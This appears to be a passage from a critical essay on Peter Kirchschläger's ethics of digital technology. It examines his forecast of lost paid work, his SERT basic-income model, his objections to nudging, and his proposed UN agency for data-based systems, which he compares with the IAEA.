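A second objection is that Kirchschläger's veto settles conflicts between a right and a benefit such as profit, but not conflicts between the rights of different individuals. He does argue that religious communities may not violate their members' rights, because people keep those rights when they enter a church or a mosque. The state may not excuse itself by saying that members can leave, because it would then be consenting to the violation and expecting the victim to go. Nor may it appeal to the community's collective freedom of religion, since group rights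 exist only to serve individuals. But sometimes individuals have rights on both sides. If a health service pools medical records without consent, it may save some patients and violate the privacy of others. If every violation is unacceptable, as he writes in the 2025 article, then pooling the records and not pooling them are both unacceptable. The eight criteria do not help here, because both rights meet them. One needs a way to weigh the rights, such as asking whether a less intrusive method would save as many patients.

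One may also doubt whether a minimum is enough, since a technology could respect every human right and still make life lonelier or duller. Kirchschläger's chapter answers this in part by including responsibility and justice, which can go further than rights do. He also leaves the list of rights open to additions as new threats appear. His former doctoral student Meier (2024), in *The Future of Work*, also grounds human dignity in vulnerability, but judges automation by the capabilities approach, which looks at what people are actually able to do and be. He proposes a list of ten central capabilities, revised with a particular focus on work. This approach seems better suited to a subject like work, where much of what people fear losing goes beyond the minimum.

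### A worked case: the loss of paid work

In the book, Kirchschläger forecasts a "massive reduction in paid professional tasks". He gives more detail in *99 %* (Kromp and Gulnerits 2025), a magazine feature that includes an interview with him. He expects data-based systems to displace people in all occupations, and to take over some of his own tasks as a professor, because they are cheaper even where their work is worse. He cites studies that put the loss at 50 per cent, or 70 to 80 per cent, of paid tasks, and expects fundamental change in about five years.

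His remarks in the interview fit the three standards well, although he does not arrange them that way:

- *Responsibility.* A few multinational companies drive the change and present everyone else with a fait accompli. He finds it irresponsible to tell workers to improve their digital skills, because nobody knows what jobs will look like, and a change to the whole system should not be the individual's burden.
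- *Justice.* Machines work day and night without holidays, so the economy produces more, but fewer people share in the proceeds.
- *Human rights.* Less paid work is not in itself an ethical problem and may even be good. It becomes one if people can no longer live in dignity.

The last judgment follows from the criterion of fundamentality if people need the income from a job more than the job itself. That is plausible, but the Universal Declaration recognises a right to work as well as a right to an adequate standard of living. Kirchschläger would have to explain why his criteria support only the right to an adequate standard of living, or how people could exercise the right to work without being paid.

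The evidence for the forecast is mixed. Kromp and Gulnerits compare it with the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, in which the Forum expects 92 million jobs to disappear by 2030 and 170 million new ones to appear, a net gain of 78 million. The Forum expects fewer jobs for cashiers and administrative assistants and more for nurses, educators and delivery drivers. Kirchschläger counts tasks and the Forum counts jobs, so the two forecasts do not directly contradict each other. An accountant who hands half her tasks to a machine may take on new ones, or her firm may give her remaining tasks to a colleague and dismiss her. But Kirchschläger also calls it a mistake to expect that more jobs will arise, which does contradict the Forum's forecast.

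Figures from 2026 support him on what machines can do. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent managed 2.5 per cent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Firms have been slower to change. Only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to census figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and 16 per cent of US employees told Gallup they use it daily, in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). None of these figures measures job losses. They make a large reduction in tasks look quite possible, but five years looks short for a change across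 the whole economy. Kirchschläger wavers between calling the reduction a "realistic scenario" and calling it a fact.

### SERT

Kirchschläger's remedy is the Society-, Entrepreneurship-, Research-Time Model, or SERT. Under it, everyone receives a basic income high enough to live in dignity, not just to survive. In return, people must do "society time", which is useful work for society in a field they choose. Anyone who runs a business, does research or takes part in innovation is exempt. Kirchschläger would use his own society time to help refugees and migrants.

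An unconditional basic income comes without any such duty. Kirchschläger wants society time to replace what paid work gives people besides money, such as a daily structure, a sense of purpose, and practice in dealing with people they did not choose. He does not share the usual worry that people would be lazy without a condition. He says he trusts them to do something sensible with their time, and he considers abuse of welfare statistically irrelevant.

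The condition is hard to reconcile with Kirchschläger's own account of human rights. Under his criterion of categorical character, nobody should have to meet a condition to live in dignity. If the state stops the income of a man who refuses to do his society time, it makes his dignified life depend on a service. If it keeps paying him, the income is unconditional. Kirchschläger could propose a lower, unconditional amount, with the rest paid for society time, but the lower amount would have to be enough for a life in dignity, and the rest would be something like a wage.

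The interviewer asks whether the exemption for entrepreneurs would cover a brothel owner. Kirchschläger admits that people will disagree about the social value of such a business, but he would still define the exemption broadly, out of respect for entrepreneurship. So a cleaner who lost her job would owe society a service, while the owner of a pointless but profitable company would not. This difference needs a better defence under a standard of justice that includes everyone.

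Kirchschläger would pay for SERT by taxing the companies that profit from data-based systems, with the global minimum tax on multinationals as a first step. He would start in the regions that lose the most paid work and gradually extend the model to the whole world. He thinks governments could agree on such taxes quickly once more people are unemployed than welfare systems can support. This may be realistic, but it means that help would arrive only after welfare systems were already overwhelmed.

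The 2021 book covers SERT only briefly, together with the case against aiming for full employment. The 2025 book, *Ethics and the Digital Transformation of Human Work*, is devoted to SERT and names it in the subtitle. The five-year horizon and the regional start come from the interview that accompanied its publication. *The "AI" revolution* (2025), a short notice from the University of Lucerne, mentions that the Swiss newspaper SonntagsZeitung discussed the book and asked whether AI might create more jobs than it destroys. Meier reaches a more modest conclusion for Switzerland, stressing an active system of social assistance for times when work is scarce.

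### A contrast: nudging

On paid work, Kirchschläger accepts the technology and proposes changing the economy around it, but he objects to nudging itself. A nudge steers people towards a choice without forbidding the others. For example, a canteen might put the fruit at eye level and the cake at the back. He discusses nudging under the heading "Manipulation of Humans". *Digital Transformation and Ethics in the Context of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Das 2021), a review of the book, quotes his main complaint, that people "are influenced without noticing or being able to notice" it.

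The principle of vulnerability explains why hidden influence matters to Kirchschläger. It protects people's first-person perspective, and so their ability to lead their own lives for reasons they can examine. People cannot examine or resist an influence they cannot notice. A good purpose would not make such influence acceptable, because benefits do not offset a violation.

The complaint is too broad to describe all nudges. Anyone can see where the cake is, and a sign could explain why it is there. The complaint fits "hyper-nudging" much better, which the book discusses in a separate section. In hyper-nudging, a system uses personal data to adjust its influence on each user from moment to moment. A betting app might learn that one customer gives in late at night after losing, and send him an offer then. He sees the offer but cannot know why it came at that time. A reasonable limit would be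 to allow influences that people can recognise and refuse, and to ban those that work only while hidden. In the 2022 paper, Kirchschläger writes more generally of forgoing systems that violate human rights, on ethical grounds. For the betting app, this would mean giving up the personalised timing, even if the company could still offer bets.

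## The proposal for a UN agency and the reviews of the book

Someone needs the power to stop harmful systems, and Kirchschläger does not expect companies to stop themselves. In chapter 8 of the book he therefore proposes a standard, "human rights-based data-based systems" (HRBDS), and a UN agency to enforce it. In the 2025 article he illustrates his doubts about companies with Meta, which announced that it would cut back its moderation of hate speech, and Google, which dropped its principles for responsible AI. The book covers the standard and the agency only briefly, so most of the detail below comes from papers he wrote in 2024 and 2025.

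### Human rights from design to use

HRBDS means that human rights apply to a system's design, development, production, distribution and use. Kirchschläger also includes "non-use", which means deciding not to use a system because of human rights concerns.

The designers of software that sorts job applications, for example, would have to decide whether it may guess that an applicant is pregnant. Its developers would have to ask where the old applications in the training data came from, and whether the people who labelled them earned a living wage. An employer who uses it would have to give rejected applicants a way to complain. If every version turned out to discriminate, the employer would have to go back to reading the applications.

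In *Securing a peaceful, sustainable, and humane future*, Kirchschläger (2024) adds a precautionary approach, stronger human rights instruments specifically for these systems, and support for algorithms that advance human rights.

Kirchschläger prefers human rights to a more demanding ethic because they set only a minimum standard. In the 2025 article, he argues that such a standard does not stifle technical progress, and that human rights even help innovation by protecting free thought, free expression and access to information.

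But HRBDS requires more than a minimum. Human rights must be "respected, protected, implemented, and realized", and realising a right takes more than not violating it. *An International Data-Based Systems Agency IDA* (2024) goes further and makes the agency responsible for ensuring that systems promote peace and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which range from ending hunger to protecting the oceans. A chess program violates nobody's rights, but it doesn't promote these goals. To allow such programs, Kirchschläger would have to say clearly that respect for human rights is a condition for approval and that the agency only encourages the rest.

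### From DSA to IDA

In the 2021 book, Kirchschläger calls the agency the International Data-Based Systems Agency, or DSA. Kirby, the Australian judge, is the only endorser who mentions it. He says Kirchschläger also proposes "30 principles to govern its potential role and work".

The proposal seems to originate with the book. In a column, *An AI future worthy of humanity*, Kirchschläger writes that he proposed both HRBDS and the agency "two years ago". He treats a statement of May 2023 as recent, so "two years ago" means 2021. The column appeared in ETH Zurich's blog, according to a University of Lucerne notice, *ETH Zukunftsblog*. For the agency, the 2025 article also cites none of his work from before the book. By the time of the column he had changed the abbreviation from DSA to IDA, perhaps because DSA also stands for the EU's Digital Services Act.

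The later papers give the agency three tasks. It would approve systems before they reach the market, monitor whether anyone violates human rights with them, and help countries cooperate on the technology. The longer 2024 paper describes its powers in detail:

- It could permit or prohibit research and development projects, and decide whether a finished system may go on sale. Kirchschläger compares both powers to the approval of medicines.
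- It could demand reports and operating records, and send inspectors with "access at all times to all places and data".
- A state, a civil society group or the agency itself could start a procedure. In an emergency, the agency could act alone.
- It would first call on the offender to put things right, and then report the case to the UN's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
- If that failed, it could fine a state a percentage of its annual budget, or a company a percentage of its profit before tax. It could also suspend their membership and call for the system's disconnection.

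The General Assembly would elect the director general, the board and the committees that enforce the rules. A council with representatives of states, companies and civil society would only advise.

The comparison with medicines is helpful for a system with one purpose. A regulator can test whether a tumour classifier finds tumours, just as it tests whether a drug lowers blood pressure. A general-purpose language model has no single use to test, since it may help one person with a tax return and another with a fraud. The comparison also supports less than Kirchschläger proposes, because medicines are approved by national or regional authorities rather than a world agency, and these authorities usually step in when a company wants to test a drug on people, not when a chemist has an idea. "Data-based system" is also such a broad term that the agency might have to examine payroll programs unless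 it set a threshold.

Because the fines would be based on profit, a company that makes no profit would owe nothing, and young technology companies often run at a loss for years while they grow. Fining companies a percentage of revenue would avoid this problem.

### The 30 principles

The list that accompanies the 2024 commentary ends with four principles that give an idea of the whole:

- *Principle 27.* Everyone who designs, makes, operates or uses a system must be accountable and able to take legal and ethical responsibility.
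- *Principle 28.* The principles are indivisible.
- *Principle 29.* Only humans may change or add to them.
- *Principle 30.* Any change must "undoubtedly" serve human rights and the Sustainable Development Goals.

The 29th principle follows directly from Kirchschläger's argument that machines cannot set ethical rules for themselves. The 28th is consistent with his refusal to weigh rights violations against benefits, but it offers no guidance when two rights conflict, as with pooled medical records.

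The 30th may be too strict for its purpose. Few changes are beyond doubt, so any member who disliked a change could object on this ground. That would make it hard to correct the rules for a technology that, as Kirchschläger stresses, changes fast.

### Why he rejects the alternatives

Kirchschläger sorts existing efforts into three groups. "The sermons" are declarations and guidelines, which nobody has to follow. "The locals" are national and regional laws, such as the EU's AI Act. "The international players" are proposals for a world body modeled on either the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives governments scientific advice, or the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel.

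He asks three questions about each group and answers no every time: whether it can stop a state or company from violating human rights, whether it requires technology companies to change their practices, and whether anyone can hold them accountable under it.

This complaint is fair to the sermons but wrong about the AI Act, which prohibits some practices outright and allows fines of up to seven per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. His other complaint about regional laws is better, because they apply only within their region while the systems are used everywhere.

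Kirchschläger rejects the IPCC model because such a panel has no legal authority or means of enforcement. He objects to the ICAO model because aviation is a self-contained industry, whereas data-based systems cut across all industries. Dorian Selz, a software entrepreneur, uses the aviation comparison in his endorsement of the book, writing that people fly without fear because of tight regulation.

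### The atomic-energy analogy

Kirchschläger models his proposed agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which he calls a UN agency with "teeth". He argues that humanity built and used the atomic bomb, but then restricted nuclear research and development despite strong resistance. In his view, international rules and the IAEA are the main reasons nothing worse happened.

One objection to the proposal is that software is not like uranium. *Governing Global Existential AI Risks*, a policy brief that Kirchschläger co-wrote with Ahmed for T20 Brasil, a group of think tanks advising the G20, acknowledges "disparities" between AI and nuclear technology. It argues that the IAEA still offers lessons on how countries can cooperate to manage a complex risk while sharing the benefits. It also holds that the potential dangers of data-based systems exceed those of nuclear weapons.

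This is reasonable as a general lesson, since both technologies can do good and harm and both cross borders, but it doesn't show that an agency of the same type would work. Enriching uranium for a bomb takes large plants, and inspectors can weigh and seal the material, but those methods don't work on a file that can be copied in minutes. Kirchschläger's objection to the ICAO model also applies here, because nuclear power is at least as self-contained as aviation.

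The IDA would also need far stronger powers than the agency it takes as its model:

| | IAEA | Proposed IDA |
|---|---|---|
| Members | States | States and non-state actors |
| What inspectors check | Nuclear material and sites under safeguards agreements | Design, production and use of any data-based system |
| Approval of products | None; national authorities license reactors | Required before sale |
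| Fines | None | A share of a state's budget or a company's profit |
| Last resort | Report to the Security Council; suspend assistance and membership rights | The same, plus a call for disconnection |

Some of the wording for the IDA closely follows the IAEA's 1956 statute, including the phrase about inspectors' access "at all times to all places and data". In practice, each state's safeguards agreement determines what IAEA inspectors can see. When a state breaks the rules, the IAEA may call for the return of materials and equipment the state received, while the IDA would call for disconnection. The IAEA can ask for these things back because states obtained them through the agency, but most developers would need only permission from the IDA.

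That permission would matter only where states had agreed to require it. In the 2024 commentary, Kirchschläger wants a UN resolution to adopt the agency's statute. A General Assembly resolution could approve the text but could not by itself make a state pay a share of the agency's budget. States would have to ratify a treaty for that, as they did for the IAEA, and those with the most advanced systems would have the most to lose. If they stayed out or broke the rules, the agency could report them to the Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a response.

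The nuclear record is also more mixed than Kirchschläger suggests. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested nuclear weapons after the IAEA was founded, and North Korea expelled its inspectors. The claim is a little more careful in the project's entry on the website of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, where the restriction is said to have succeeded "to the greatest possible extent".

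His second precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Companies resisted that too, but the ozone hole is now slowly closing. This is a better example of success, but it supports a different policy. The protocol covered a short list of substances from a limited number of factories, and industry could develop substitutes. It suggests that states can agree to ban a few clearly harmful products, such as apps that sexualise pictures of children, but it provides little evidence about whether they could license a whole technology.

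### Could the agency switch a system off?

In the longer 2024 paper, Kirchschläger argues that the agency is realistic for three technical reasons. Data-based systems need electricity, so cutting the power would stop them. They depend on a flow of data, so disconnecting them would also stop them. They leave traces while they run, so it is possible to find out who is responsible.

These reasons apply to a chatbot that a company runs in its own data centre, because the company can shut it down, the authorities know where the building is, and the servers record what users ask. Even then, it follows only that somebody can stop the system. A government that uses such a system to spy on its own citizens also controls the power supply and the records.

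The argument is much weaker for a model that anyone can download. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, and some developers publish them. If a company published the weights of an image model, 100,000 people could copy them before the agency found that the model violates human rights.

- *Power.* The agency would have to cut off 100,000 homes and offices, and it would not know which ones. A laptop can also run on its battery.
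- *Connection.* Training takes enormous amounts of data, but a finished model needs only the user's request. It works just as well with the network cable unplugged.
- *Traces.* The model may leave records on the user's own computer, where the user can delete them. A picture may show signs that a machine made it without revealing whose machine it was.

Kirchschläger's main example is an app that sexualises pictures of children. An agency could keep the app off the market, but someone with a suitable image model at home would not need it. Police could still investigate that person and courts could still punish them, as with other crimes committed in private, but such ordinary law enforcement doesn't depend on an off-switch.

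Approval before release is the more promising part of the plan, because no copies are in circulation yet. It would have to be stricter for downloadable models than for others. A company can correct a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and they can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The agency would therefore have to judge what a downloadable model could do without its safeguards. Even then, one leak, or one developer in a country outside the system, would be enough to put copies into circulation.

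Kirchschläger could repair his argument by basing it on control of hardware. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make and are harder to hide than files. Inspectors could count the chips, roughly as the IAEA accounts for uranium. This would help control who builds the next powerful model, but not what people do with models they have already downloaded.

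### Support, and what the UN has set up so far

According to the 2025 article, the proposal has the support of Pope Francis, the Dalai Lama, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the Elders, though not all of them endorsed this design. Guterres said he would be "favorable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, and the Elders asked for a treaty to create an "international AI safety agency". Kirchschläger also quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who wants a body like the IAEA, but one that sets limits on the technology without trying to stop its spread altogether.

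The UN has so far taken a different approach. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the dialogue's first meeting scheduled for July 2026 in Geneva. The panel assesses research and the dialogue brings governments and others together to talk, but neither can approve a system, inspect a company or impose a fine. The panel resembles the IPCC model, which Kirchschläger considers too weak.

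### Endorsements and reviews

The book opens with fifteen pages headed "Reviews", which contain 53 endorsements from people including a cardinal, a former prime minister of Slovenia, the artist Ai Weiwei and the chairman of a lift manufacturer. Some describe the argument well, as Kirby does, but none contains a criticism. They show that Kirchschläger has admirers in many fields, but they don't replace an independent assessment.

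The book has also had at least three journal reviews. Das, who works on science policy at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi, reviews it favourably in the context of "responsible research and innovation", a framework that the EU uses in its research funding and in which ethics is a key element. He thinks it clarifies the main terms of the debate, and he recommends it to scholars and social scientists. His one complaint, that the book has no index, is fair for such a long work on so many subjects.

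Most of the two-page review summarises the book chapter by chapter, and Das does not test any of the arguments. His summary of chapter 8 mentions SERT, insurance, taxes, patents, research and education, but not the agency. Some of his wording also closely matches the book's endorsements, which makes his praise weaker evidence of an independent judgement than it first appears. Mutuma Ruteere, a former UN special rapporteur on racism, calls the book a "timely caution that ethics and human rights should be at the core" of new technologies, and Das uses the same words without naming him. His remarks that AI is not "energy neutral" and that technical fixes are no "silver bullets" echo the endorsement by the environmentalist Nnimmo Bassey.

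Claudia Paganini reviewed the book in German in *Communicatio Socialis* (2022). The three-page review is available only to subscribers. Nomos publishes both the journal and the book.

Darius Meier wrote the third review, for *Aufbruch*, a magazine on religion and society. A University of Lucerne notice, *"Aufbruch": High time for ethical baselines for robots & co.*, identifies him as a doctoral student at the Institute of Social Ethics. Meier knew the subject well, but Kirchschläger headed his institute.
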